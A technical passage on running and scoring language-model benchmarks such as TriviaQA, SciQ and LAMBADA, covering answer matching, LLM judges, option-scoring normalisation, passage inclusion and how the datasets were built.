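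The number of examples can also change the ranking. MPT 7B scores three points higher than Falcon 7B with no examples but three points lower with five examples. With 64 examples they are practically level, since a score near 61% on 7,993 questions has a standard error of about half a point.

For its chat-model runs, *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* put each question into the model's own chat format and allowed up to 400 tokens for the reply. With 500 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about two points, so such a run can detect a large loss of knowledge but not a small one.

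### Where the answer ends and what counts as a match

A base model usually keeps writing after it has answered, so the software has to decide where the answer ends. *Conformal Language Modeling* (2023) cuts the text at the first line break, comma or period. This rule reduces "The Guns of Navarone, a 1961 film" to the correct answer, "The Guns of Navarone". But it also shortens "St. Louis" to "St" and "Tulsa, Oklahoma" to "Tulsa", which is marked correct only if the accepted answers include the city alone. Stopping only at a line break avoids these cuts but leaves any extra words in the answer.

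The software then cleans up both the model's answer and the listed ones. According to *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations* (2025), TriviaQA's own code removes underscores, changes capitals to lower case, deletes punctuation and articles ("a", "an", "the"), and removes extra spaces. Suppose the model answers "Guns of Navarone (1961)" and the listed answer is "The Guns of Navarone". After the clean-up, the software compares

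guns of navarone 1961

with

guns of navarone

The strings differ, so exact match gives no credit. F1 compares the words instead. Three of the model's four words are in the listed answer, so precision is 3/4. All three words of the listed answer are in the model's, so recall is 1. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 1 ÷ 1.75 ≈ 0.86

A third rule, common for chat models, accepts any reply that contains a listed answer. The table shows how all three rules mark complete replies, assuming the list has no other forms of the title.

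| Reply | Right? | Exact match | F1 | Contains the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the guns of navarone. | Yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Guns of Navarone (1961) | Yes | 0 | 0.86 | 1 |
| It was The Guns of Navarone, a 1961 film. | Yes | 0 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Zulu, not The Guns of Navarone | No | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Force 10 from Navarone | No | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |

The wrong reply about *Zulu* gets a higher F1 score than the correct full sentence. F1 is therefore a poor substitute for judging whether an answer is right, although it shows when a model often comes close to the listed wording.

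The "contains" rule suits long replies but can mark wrong ones correct. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, give the example of a question about the city where Dante was born, with "Florence", "City of Florence" and "Italy" as accepted answers. Under the "contains" rule, "Rome, Italy" would pass, and so would a list of several cities that included Florence. If a model writes out its reasoning, the rule can also accept a name that the model considered and rejected, or a token limit can cut off the reply before the answer.

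Aliases don't help with every question, because Joshi and colleagues accept only one form of a number or a free phrase. If the accepted answer is "9 kilometres", then "nine kilometres" is wrong under exact match and gets half credit under F1, as does the incorrect "9 miles".

### How often the marking is wrong

*Encyclopedic VQA* (2023) illustrates how strict exact match can be without aliases. The test asks questions about pictures and lists one answer per question. Exact match agreed with human judges in 68% of cases, and every disagreement was a correct answer that exact match marked wrong. BEM, a small language model trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, agreed with the judges in 96%.

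*Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) checked how well automatic marking works on TriviaQA. The researchers collected five systems' answers to 1,938 questions and marked them both by hand and automatically. One system, DPR + FiD, retrieved 100 passages for each question and wrote a short answer. The researchers used exact match for its answers and the "contains" rule for the other four systems' longer replies. The last column shows how often the automatic and human decisions agreed.

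| System | Human marking | String matching | Difference in points | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR + FiD | 81.5% | 73.5% | 8.0 | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.4% | 71.0% | 7.4 | 92.3% |
| ChatGPT | 84.5% | 76.7% | 7.8 | 92.3% |
| GPT-4 | 90.2% | 82.1% | 8.1 | 91.1% |
| Bing Chat | 89.6% | 81.6% | 8.0 | 89.8% |

For GPT-4, the two methods disagreed on 8.9% of the answers, and string matching gave a score 8.1 points too low, so it must have wrongly rejected 8.5% of the answers and wrongly accepted only 0.4%. The same calculation for Bing Chat gives 9.1% and 1.1%. For all five systems, string matching rejected about one correct answer in ten.

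On TriviaQA, string matching kept the systems in the same order and underestimated them by an almost constant amount. It is a reasonable way to compare similar models on that test, even though it understates what each of them knows. Wang and colleagues conclude that string matching is unsuitable because it changes the ranking of systems, as it did on Natural Questions, where it moved DPR + FiD ahead of ChatGPT and underestimated the systems by 10 to 17 points. Adding eight points to any published score would be a mistake, because the error depends on how the model words its answers and on the exact matching rule.

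More flexible patterns do not solve the problem. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) looked at CuratedTREC, whose answer keys are search patterns that allow for variations in wording. Marking with these patterns still underestimated accuracy by 9.9% on average compared with human marking.

Early attempts to use a language model as the judge were unreliable. Wang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 mark answers to Natural Questions. Its marks matched human marks on 93.6% of DPR + FiD's short answers, compared with 89.7% for string matching. On Bing Chat's long replies, the match fell to 69.5%, compared with 82.3% for string matching. A second human agreed with the first on at least 95% of the answers from every system.

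Newer judges are at least more consistent with one another. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared judges based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and found 98.2% agreement on short factual answers. Both judges could still be wrong, since two models can make the same mistakes. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best tools for deciding whether two phrases mean the same thing are the models being tested. A sample of human judgments remains the best check on any automatic judge.

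Using a judge may also change which replies count towards the score. Calderon and colleagues leave out replies that are partly correct or don't attempt an answer, then divide the number of correct replies by the total number of correct and incorrect ones. A model that gets 70 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 10 scores 70 ÷ 90, or 78%, compared with 70% under the usual TriviaQA rule. Fewer than 5% of the replies in their data were left out, but the difference could be large for a model that often declines to answer.

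### Common facts, rare facts and larger models

Quiz writers chose the facts that TriviaQA asks about, and a closed-book score shows what share of those facts a model can recall. Among the answers that Joshi and colleagues sampled and matched to Wikipedia titles, 32% were people, 23% places and 5% organizations. The questions contain several clues. Almost three quarters specify the kind of answer quite precisely, as in "What fragrant essential oil is obtained from Damask Rose?", and a third mention a time. A model that recognizes one clue can often answer without knowing the other facts in the question.

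Quiz writers also tend to choose facts that appear many times on the web. Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mention both the main subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question about Dante's birthplace. To find these mentions, they ran a program that links names to database entries on 2.1 terabytes of text, which took about three weeks on a computer with 128 processor cores. For many TriviaQA questions, they found between 100 and 100,000 documents that mention both the subject and the answer.

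The count of relevant documents is rough. In a sample of 300 documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% had some relevant information. The count still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000. GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on different data from BLOOM, showed the same pattern.

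The overall score therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model. A model that answers 25% of rare questions and 55% of common ones correctly scores 40% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 52% on a test where nine questions in ten are common. A high TriviaQA score is weak evidence that a model knows obscure facts, because missing the obscure questions barely lowers the score when there are few of them.

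To test whether rare questions are harder for other reasons, Kandpal and colleagues looked at people who answered Natural Questions with the relevant text in front of them. These people did best on the questions with the fewest training documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. When GPT-Neo models received a paragraph with the answer, they too did better on the rare questions. This suggests that the models' difficulty was remembering the facts.

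Kandpal and colleagues then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. For the second version, they chose 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency band and deleted all the relevant documents, about 30% of the training data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and only a little on those with few. This supports the view that the documents caused the better recall, although the second model also trained for 30% fewer steps. Questions with few documents are a weak control for the shorter training, because both models did so poorly on them that accuracy could not have fallen much. Keeping the documents for some of the well-documented questions would have provided a better comparison.

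Model size matters even for common facts. On questions with over 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was more than four times as accurate as the one with 560 million parameters. The five-shot Llama 2 scores above also rise with size, from 72.1% for the smallest model to 79.6%, 84.5% and then 87.6% for the largest. But the four 7B models in that table range from 61.2% to 72.1%, so training data and methods can matter as much as a large increase in size. Scores also don't always rise with size. Claude 3 was one exception in the tests by Monteiro and colleagues, though they had to guess many of the sizes from names and prices.

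*NanoKnow* (2026) repeats the size comparison with small models whose training data are public. Closed-book accuracy rose with size on Natural Questions and SQuAD. Supplying a relevant passage from the training data helped larger models less. On Natural Questions, it multiplied accuracy by 2.4 for the smallest models and by 1.9 for the largest.

### A formula for recall

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and size into one equation. They did not use trivia. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked automatically whether the papers existed, had the right details and suited the topic. For the 16 models in the main analysis, the best fit was

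quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + c)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic and c is a constant. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps the result between 0 and 1. Take a model with a quality of 0.5 on some topic, so that the expression in brackets is zero. A model ten times larger would reach σ(1.48), or 0.81. A topic with ten times as many works would raise the original model only to σ(0.46), or 0.61.

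The reasoning behind the equation is that a model stores more facts than it has separate dimensions for, so the facts interfere with one another. Repeating a fact in the training data strengthens its signal, and a larger model has less interference, so recall depends on the ratio of signal to noise. Smith and colleagues present this as motivation for the equation, not as proof.

The two variables explain only 60% of the variation in quality, and models of equal size differed by up to 0.23. The number of scholarly works is only a proxy for what the training data contained, and nobody has shown that the same coefficients apply to trivia. Timing may explain some of the remaining variation. *LMEnt* (2025), which followed facts through a model's training, found that frequency alone does not determine which facts the model learns and forgets, and suggests that when a fact first appears also matters.

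The extra facts that larger models recall are mostly less common ones. The papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic.

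Kandpal and colleagues made a more extreme projection in 2022. They calculated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare facts in Natural Questions, over five million times as many as the largest one they tested. Both estimates extrapolate far beyond the data and assume that training methods stay the same. They show that increasing size alone is an inefficient way to learn rare facts, but they are poor forecasts of what future models will know.

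### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

A model may have learned a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the original text up to where the answer appears and asked it either to continue the text or to answer a question. If it was right more than half the time on at least one of these tasks, they counted the fact as stored. To count the fact as known, they required the model to answer four ordinary questions correctly without the text. These used two wordings in each direction, such as where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

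GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them directly. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored after one success but as not known after one failure. A model with an independent 93% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four only 75% of the time. TriviaQA asks each question once, so this effect should lower its scores less.

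The comparison between rare and popular facts is more informative because the same definitions apply to both. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited fifth. Of the stored facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. For the strongest models, a fact's popularity seems to affect whether the model can directly recall it more than whether the model has learned it. Smaller models still lack many of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts neither stored nor known was 85% for the 1B version and 23% for the 27B version.

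Recall also depended on the direction of the question, but not on its wording. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text and 74% when it reversed that order. So whether a model answers a quiz question correctly can depend on which half of the fact the question asks for.

Models recalled more when they could reason in writing before answering. Those trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. A base model that answers immediately after "A:" relies on direct recall, so a reasoning model can beat it without having learned more facts. A TriviaQA report should therefore specify whether the model could reason first.

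## Running SciQ with or without the passage

Like TriviaQA, SciQ can test reading or memory, depending on whether the prompt includes the passage. Its passages are much better evidence than TriviaQA's documents, because people wrote each question about a particular textbook paragraph that contains the answer. A model given the paragraph only has to find a fact in a few sentences, while a model without it has to know some science. Published results for both tasks appear under the name SciQ.

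### From textbook paragraph to multiple-choice question

Welbl and colleagues wanted crowd workers to write questions like those in school science exams. Crowd workers are not usually science teachers, so the researchers gave them passages to write about. The passages came from 28 books on biology, chemistry, earth science and physics, from elementary school to introductory college level. The researchers also considered Simple Wikipedia, but its articles often give very specific facts, such as the length and weight of a bird called the hoatzin. A program then picked paragraphs from the books with enough simple statements. It didn't count sentences that were very short or long, mentioned a graph or table, or contained absolute words such as "never".

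In the first step, a worker saw three paragraphs, chose one and wrote a question it answered. The instructions were to ask about general principles rather than specific facts, avoid yes/no questions and limit answers to three words. Workers rejected all three paragraphs 12.1% of the time. If they judged each paragraph independently, they would have rejected a single paragraph about half the time (the cube root of 0.121 is 0.49), so offering three avoided a lot of wasted work.

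In the second step, another worker checked the question and added three distractors. About 93% of the questions passed the check. The worker saw six distractors suggested by a model, could accept up to two and had to write at least one. Welbl and colleagues began requiring workers to write one after a pilot, because it made them pay more attention. The model supplied 36.1% of the final distractors.

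The model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Welbl and colleagues trained it to tell the wrong options in 3,705 real exam questions from random expressions, using clues such as length, grammar and whether two words belong to the same category. It classified 94.2% of held-out examples correctly, but this task is fairly easy. The model then ranked almost 489,000 expressions for each new question. For a question about which element amines contain (nitrogen), it suggested oxygen and hydrogen, but also "nutrient" and "soil", which aren't elements.

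The whole project cost $10,415 and produced 13,679 questions, or about 76 cents per question. The test set contains 1,000 of them.

Welbl and colleagues showed people 100 pairs of questions, each with one from a real exam and one from SciQ, and asked which came from the exam. People chose correctly 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 100 pairs, the standard error is five points, so the true figure could be as high as about 65%. The result supports the claim that SciQ questions look like exam questions, but it doesn't show that they are equally difficult. Aristo, a system that combined several methods, scored 77.4% on SciQ and 71.3% on real exams.

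A second experiment gives better evidence that the questions are useful. Adding SciQ to the training data of two neural readers raised their accuracy by 4.3 and 7.8 points on real fourth-grade questions, and by 1.8 and 3.3 points on eighth-grade questions. Earlier attempts with purely synthetic questions had lowered overall performance, so extra data alone does not explain the gain.

### What the 2017 scores measured

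The neural readers scored about 74% on SciQ, below the 80.0% of a plain text search, even though both drew on the same collection of documents. Welbl and colleagues gave the readers passages built from search results instead of the original paragraphs. For each question, they ran five queries, one with the question alone and four that each added one of the answer options, and joined the top three results from each query into one passage.

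A text search can only find text that shares words with the question and an option. If that is enough to score 80%, most SciQ questions require little reasoning beyond finding the right statement. But a system still needs relevant information. One that reasoned over hand-collected tables scored only 31.8%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, because its tables did not cover SciQ's topics.

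The human score of 87.8% comes from 13 people who each answered 50 questions and could search the web. It therefore measures how well they could look up school science, not how much they remembered or how well they read the passages. A model that scores 90% without the passage has done better from memory than they did with a search engine. The human score is of little use for judging a model that was given the passage.

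Welbl and colleagues give the human score a margin of ±0.045, apparently 4.5 percentage points, but don't explain it. Chance alone would make individual scores on 50 questions vary by about that much, so the margin probably describes the spread among the 13 people. The standard error of their average is closer to 1.3 points.

### Two tools with different prompts

Welbl and colleagues left the passage out of the multiple-choice task because it makes the questions trivial, as the first four training questions show. One asks which type of radioactive decay is the least dangerous, and its passage says that "alpha decay is the least dangerous". Another asks what type of organism people commonly use to make foods such as cheese and yogurt. The options are mesophilic organisms, protozoa, gymnosperms and viruses, and the passage says that mesophilic organisms have important uses in making both foods.

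Always choosing the option that appears in the passage would get three of these four questions right. The fourth is about changes such as a liquid becoming a solid. Its passage contains both "endothermic" and "exothermic", so the model has to find the right sentence, but the passage still repeats the question almost word for word.

Welbl and colleagues made a separate direct-answer version of SciQ to test reading. It supplies the passage but no options, so the model has to mark the answer in the text. BiDAF, the neural reader that scored 40% on TriviaQA's Wikipedia documents, got 66.7% exact match on this version.

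The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-evaluation-harness) runs SciQ as a multiple-choice task with the passage included. Its tutorial *Your First Task* gives SciQ as an example of a multiple-choice task and includes a template with SciQ's field names. The prompt contains the passage, then "Question:" and the question, then "Answer:". It doesn't list the options because the harness uses option scoring.

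EvalScope's *SciQ* page describes a very different prompt. It contains no passage, lists the four options as A to D and tells the model to reply only in the form "ANSWER: [LETTER]". Both the template and the prompt lengths show that the passage is left out, since the longest prompt has 505 characters, including the instructions, question and options. The page could still give the impression that the model sees a passage, because it labels the test "ReadingComprehension" and mentions that supporting paragraphs are available.

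A reader can't tell from "SciQ, zero-shot" alone which of these tasks the model performed. Naming the software helps but is not enough, because users can change the template. lm-evaluation-harness' *Task Configuration Reference* gives the location of SciQ's task file and explains how a new file can reuse an existing one and replace selected settings. To remove the passage, a tester can create such a file with a shorter prompt and a new task name to keep the results distinct. The harness can also print the first few prompts before a run, which is the quickest way to check what the model will receive.

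Even the version with passages is not purely a reading test. Welbl and colleagues could not release the text of some books, so the direct-answer version has only 884 test questions. The other 116 presumably reach the model without a passage when a tester uses the harness template. If *r* is a model's accuracy with a passage and *k* its accuracy without one, the overall score is roughly

score = 0.884 × r + 0.116 × k

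Suppose two models both answer 98% of the questions correctly when they have a passage, but one knows 60% of the answers from memory and the other 90%. They would score 93.6% and 97.1%. Someone might take the second model for a better reader, although the whole difference comes from the 116 questions without a passage. (The formula assumes that these questions are about as difficult as the rest.)

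### How much the passage adds

The best way to measure the passage's effect is to run one model twice, changing only whether the passage is included. Scores from separate studies are a poor substitute because the prompt or scoring may also differ. A score without the passage still shows the most that the passage could add. Sood and Savelka (2026), in *Punching Above Their Weight*, tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models without the passage. The version with 8 billion parameters got 90.3% by option scoring, so the passage could add at most 9.7 points.

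A smaller model can gain more from the passage because it knows fewer of the answers. Qwen3 0.6B, for example, scored 67.6% without it. The passage especially helps with option scoring, because language models tend to give a higher probability to a phrase that has just appeared. After a paragraph about mesophilic organisms, even a weak model should give the unusual phrase "mesophilic organisms" a fairly high probability.

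A tester who runs SciQ with and without the passage should compare the results question by question. Suppose that, on the 1,000 test questions, adding the passage turns 70 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. The score rises by six points, but the 10 new mistakes suggest that the passage sometimes misleads the model. Sood and Savelka use McNemar's test to compare training methods in this way. The test uses only the questions answered correctly in just one of the two runs, and checks whether chance could explain the imbalance. It can detect smaller effects than a test that treats the two scores as if they came from different questions.

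### Option scoring and the length of the answer

Without a passage, the wording of an option can matter as much as its meaning. The table shows how a model might score the cheese-and-yogurt question. The values are natural logarithms of invented probabilities, so a number closer to zero means a higher probability.

| Option | Log-probability after the question | Characters | Log-probability per character | Log-probability without the question | Increase due to the question |
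|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mesophilic organisms | −9 | 20 | −0.45 | −16 | 7 |
| viruses | −6 | 7 | −0.86 | −9 | 3 |
| protozoa | −8 | 8 | −1.00 | −12 | 4 |
| gymnosperms | −12 | 11 | −1.09 | −14 | 2 |

On raw log-probability, "viruses" scores −6 and the correct answer, "mesophilic organisms", scores −9, which makes "viruses" about 20 times as probable, and the model is marked wrong. The correct answer is longer and much less common, and someone who knew the subject might have said "bacteria" instead. Dividing by the number of characters reverses the result, because "mesophilic organisms" then scores −9 ÷ 20 = −0.45 and "viruses" scores −6 ÷ 7 ≈ −0.86. The model is now marked right, although its probabilities haven't changed.

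The harness reports both results by default. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, `acc` uses the raw log-probability and `acc_norm` divides it by the number of characters. EleutherAI, the research group behind the harness, has also described `acc_norm` as dividing by bytes, so the method seems to have changed. The two counts are the same for plain English text, where each character takes one byte, but differ for options with symbols such as β, which takes two.

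EleutherAI chose not to divide by the number of tokens, the method that Brown and colleagues used for most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tests. Because models split text into tokens differently, two models could give every possible text the same probability and still get different scores under that method.

The last column of the table shows a correction that Brown and colleagues used on a few tests. It subtracts the option's log-probability without the question, and here it also favors the correct answer. The harness offers this as `acc_mutual_info`, but it requires an extra calculation for each option.

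Length correction can favor a long wrong option over a short correct one. Once a model has produced the first part of a long word, the rest may be almost certain, so the extra characters lower the average loss per character even though they don't show that the model knows the answer.

On SciQ, dividing by the number of characters in each option usually makes little difference because the options are short. Sood and Savelka tested this correction on models they had fine-tuned on SciQ's training questions. It raised the score by 0.1 to 1.3 points for models trained only on correct answers, and changed it by between −0.9 and +0.1 points for models trained to answer with letters. On HellaSwag, a test with sentence-length options, the same correction raised one model's score from 61.7% to 80.2%.

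A one-point change can still matter when researchers compare training methods. Zhang and colleagues compared three methods for training a billion-parameter model, and their SciQ scores differed by only one point. Reporting `acc` for one model and `acc_norm` for another could easily reverse such a ranking.

### Asking for a letter instead

When the prompt lists the options, the model can compare them before choosing. It may reach the right answer by elimination, for example by ruling out viruses and gymnosperms because they have nothing to do with yogurt. The length and wording of the options also matter less because the answer is always one letter. But the model has to match each letter to the option beside it, which is difficult for some small models.

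Sood and Savelka compared the two methods on SciQ without the passage. They stopped the models from reasoning in writing before answering. For the letter method, the software chose the most probable of the four letters, so no model lost points by replying in the wrong format. The last two columns show results after they fine-tuned each model to answer SciQ's training questions with a letter.

| Model | Letter, before training | Option scoring, before training | Letter, after training | Option scoring, after training |
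|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 49.2% | 67.6% | 88.5% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88.3% | 81.9% | 93.2% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.2% | 90.3% | 96.9% | 92.6% |

Before training, the smallest model scored 18 points higher with option scoring than with letters, while the two larger models did better with letters. The scoring method therefore affects how much size seems to help. Going from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters raised the letter score by 46 points but the option score by 23.

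The training results suggest that the smallest model's main difficulty was answering with a letter. Its letter score rose by 39 points after training, while its option score rose by nine. If the model had mostly learned new science, the two gains should have been closer. A low letter score from a small model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the relevant knowledge. Using option scoring on a model trained to give letters would also underestimate what it can do.

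EvalScope's method is stricter than the one in the table because the model has to write out its reply in the required form. Spacing can also affect scores. Sood and Savelka cite research in which changing how the space after "Answer:" was handled shifted multiple-choice accuracy by up to 11% and altered the ranking of models. The harness adds this space automatically, and its tutorial warns users not to add another.

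The order of the options can also affect the score. The harness template always puts the correct answer last, which does no harm in option scoring because the prompt doesn't include the list of options. But if a tester switched to letters without shuffling the options, every answer would be D. A model biased towards D would then score high, and any model would pick up the pattern from a few solved examples. The sample question on EvalScope's page also has D as its answer. One question can't show whether there is a pattern, but counting the correct letters in the full test set would, and it is quick to do.

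### Answering from the options alone

A model may pick the correct option without using the question. The simplest check is to remove the question and see which option the model gives the highest probability. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) calls this the answer-only baseline. Ideally, its accuracy would be close to chance, which is 25% on a test with four options. In the invented example above, the model would choose the wrong option, "viruses", without the question, so this shortcut would not help it.

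SciQ's construction makes shortcuts of this kind plausible. Every correct answer comes from a question about a textbook paragraph, but many of the distractors were made up by a program or a worker. When the correct answer had several words, the program could create a distractor by replacing one of them. For "activation energy", it produced "membrane energy", "context energy" and "conversely energy". Workers removed many poor suggestions, but some of the final distractors are not real scientific terms. For example, one question has "Coriolis effect" as its answer and "muon effect" and "tropical effect" among its distractors. A model can choose correctly by recognizing the familiar phrase, without knowing anything about wind.

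A high score from the answer options alone would mean that SciQ partly measures familiarity with textbook vocabulary, which is not the knowledge its questions are meant to test. Subtracting that score from the normal one would not correct for this, because a model may also know the answers to many of the questions it can get right that way. It is more useful to exclude the questions that several models answer correctly from the options alone and report accuracy on the rest.

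Length is a less likely shortcut. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* found that always choosing the longest option did about as well as guessing on its tests. SciQ's suggestion program also took the length of the correct answer into account, which should make the options more similar in length.

Fine-tuned models need a stronger check because they can learn what typical distractors look like. *What Does My QA Model Know?* (2019), which studies models trained on science questions, describes two such checks. One is a model trained to score each option without seeing the question. The other picks the option least similar to the rest.

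Sood and Savelka trained one version of Qwen3 0.6B only on questions with their correct answers, without distractors, and its option score rose from 67.6% to 85.1%. Another version, trained to compare correct and wrong options directly, reached 90.7%. This is indirect evidence that most of the improvement did not require learning what the distractors look like, although some of the remaining 5.6 points might have come from that. The first version could still have learned the typical style of a correct answer, so the comparison doesn't rule out every shortcut.

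### Finding a fact or knowing it

With the passage, SciQ mainly measures whether a model can find a stated fact and choose the option that matches it. This is a useful basic check for a small model, but a high score is only weak evidence that the model knows science. EleutherAI treated SciQ with and without the passage as separate datasets in its research on using weaker models to train stronger ones, and reporting the scores separately is sensible.

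Without the passage, SciQ measures knowledge of school science, especially vocabulary, because the answers are short terms. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) classes SciQ as "knowledge-centric", meaning that most questions require recalling a fact with little further reasoning. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve scientific problems.

Running both versions can help explain a change in a model. If new training data raise the score without the passage but not the score with it, the model has probably learned more science. If a change to the way a model handles its input lowers only the score with the passage, the model has probably become worse at using the text it is given. Both conclusions require the same scoring method throughout, and neither is safe when the score with the passage is already close to its maximum.

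## Running LAMBADA and judging what it says about context

To find out whether a model needs SciQ's passage, a tester has to run the test with and without it. Paperno and colleagues built a similar check into LAMBADA. They had people guess the last word of each passage with and without the earlier sentences, and kept the passages for which people needed those sentences. A language model may still find the word in some other way, and even a model that uses the earlier sentences has to handle only about 75 tokens.

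### Filtering the novels

The passages come from the Book Corpus, a collection of unpublished novels. Paperno and colleagues chose these over news, Wikipedia or famous novels because outside knowledge would be less help in guessing the missing word, though this does not hold if a model trained on the same novels. After removing duplicates and potentially offensive material, they had 5,325 novels with 465 million words. They reserved half of the novels for training and took the test passages from the other half, so a system could not learn about a character from the rest of the book.

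Each passage has a target sentence, whose last word is the answer, and just enough whole sentences before it to reach 50 tokens. On average, that takes 4.6 sentences.

The researchers first filtered the passages with four simple language models, dropping a passage if any of the four gave its last word a probability of 0.00175 or more (about one in 570). They then paid people on a crowdsourcing website to read more than 200,000 of the remaining passages.

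| Step | What people did | Reason for dropping a passage | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person guessed the last word from the whole passage | Wrong guess | 84–86% |
| 2 | A second person did the same | Wrong guess | 6–7% |
| 3 | Up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each | Anyone guessed the word | 3–5% |

All percentages are of the passages that entered step 1. About one in 25 were kept, which left 10,022 passages at an average cost of $1.24 each.

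About 15 of every 100 passages got past the first reader, and only eight or nine of those also got past the second. The researchers added the second reader because a pilot had shown that some first readers were lucky or unusually good at guessing. At step 3, somebody guessed the word in roughly half of the remaining passages.

A guess had to match the exact word, so even a good synonym was marked wrong, because deciding which other words fit each passage would have cost too much. The exact-match rule favored passages whose last word two people would independently guess, and such words are not typical of English sentences.

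### Repeated words and inferred words

In more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, the answer appears before the last sentence, sometimes in another form such as a plural. In a sample of the passages that entered step 1, the share was below 15%. People evidently found it much easier to guess a word they had just read.

Names make up 48% of the answers, common nouns 37%, verbs 7.7% and pronouns 0.3%. Every answer that is a name also appears earlier in its passage. The roughly 16% of answers that don't appear earlier therefore all come from the other word classes, and they make up almost a third of the answers that aren't names. Quoted speech appears in 71% of the passages, compared with 61% in the sample from step 1. In one passage, Heather, Flannery and Gabriel discuss a craftsman, and the last sentence breaks off after "said". The reader has to work out that it is Gabriel's turn to speak.

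Two passages from Paperno and colleagues' paper show how different the items can be. In the first, the narrator remembers who last wore a set of chains and begs Sergei not to use them again. Sergei looks surprised and puts down the "chains". The reader has to connect the plea with the right object, but the answer appears earlier in the passage.

In the second passage, one character, who was afraid of losing a baby, points out that they hadn't exactly planned it. The other asks, "Do you honestly think that I would want you to have a", and the missing word is "miscarriage", which nobody has used. The reader must infer it from "lose the baby" and from what the first speaker seems to suspect. The word must also fit after "a", which rules out "abortion", for example.

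LAMBADA's accuracy score combines passages that mention the answer with passages that don't. Suppose the answer appears in 83% of the passages, and a model gets 80% of those right and 25% of the others. Its score is 0.83 × 80 + 0.17 × 25, or about 71%. Another model could also score 71% by getting 85.5% of the first group right and none of the second. A tester who saves the model's answers can separate the two groups by searching each passage for the correct word.

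### Choosing a word from the passage

In 2016, Paperno and colleagues tested language models on LAMBADA, and the models got almost none of the last words right. They did worse than picking a random word from the passage, which scored 1.6%, or a random capitalized word, which scored 7.3%.

These models were decent for their time. On a control set of about 5,000 unfiltered passages from the same novels, the best one predicted 21.9% of the last words. The filter had made failure on LAMBADA likely by removing every passage whose last word similar models could predict even slightly. An n-gram model, which predicts a word from the few words before it, had a perplexity of 3,125. Adding a cache, which makes recently used words more probable, cut this to 768 and hinted at a way forward.

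Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension*, took the idea much further and allowed only words from the passage as answers. They collected 1.8 million new passages from the Book Corpus, each ending in a word that had already appeared in the passage, and used most of them to train neural readers of a kind designed for question answering. The best reader scored 49.0% on LAMBADA, even though it could not answer the 17% of items whose answer is not in the passage. Choosing the passage's most frequent word, ignoring common function words, scored 11.7%.

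The same reader scored 9.3% on the control set, less than half the score of the best 2016 language model. Only 14.1% of the control passages contain their answer, so a system that can only choose words from the passage could hardly do well. The reader had learned to exploit a peculiarity of LAMBADA rather than to predict English text in general.

*Universal Transformers* (2018) distinguishes two settings for LAMBADA. In the language-modeling setting, which is standard and harder, the model learns only to predict the next word in ordinary text. In the reading-comprehension setting, researchers train a system for this task. Before Radford and colleagues tested GPT-2 in 2019, the best score for a language model was 19%, while a system that had to choose its answer from the passage had reached 59.23%. A modern score is comparable with one from those years only if both come from the same setting.

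Chu and colleagues also had one person guess the answers to 100 randomly chosen LAMBADA passages and label the kinds of understanding each required. Some passages have several labels.

| What the passage requires | Passages | Best reader | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a name when the passage mentions only one | 9 | 89% | 100% |
| Keep track of who is speaking | 19 | 84% | 100% |
| Match a simple reference to something mentioned | 18 | 56% | 72% |
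| Apply one rule about how stories work, such as that people don't search for someone they have just left | 16 | 50% | 88% |
| Follow a typical sequence of events or remarks | 20 | 40% | 80% |
| Work out what pronouns and similar words refer to | 21 | 38% | 90% |
| Add knowledge from outside the passage | 24 | 21% | 88% |

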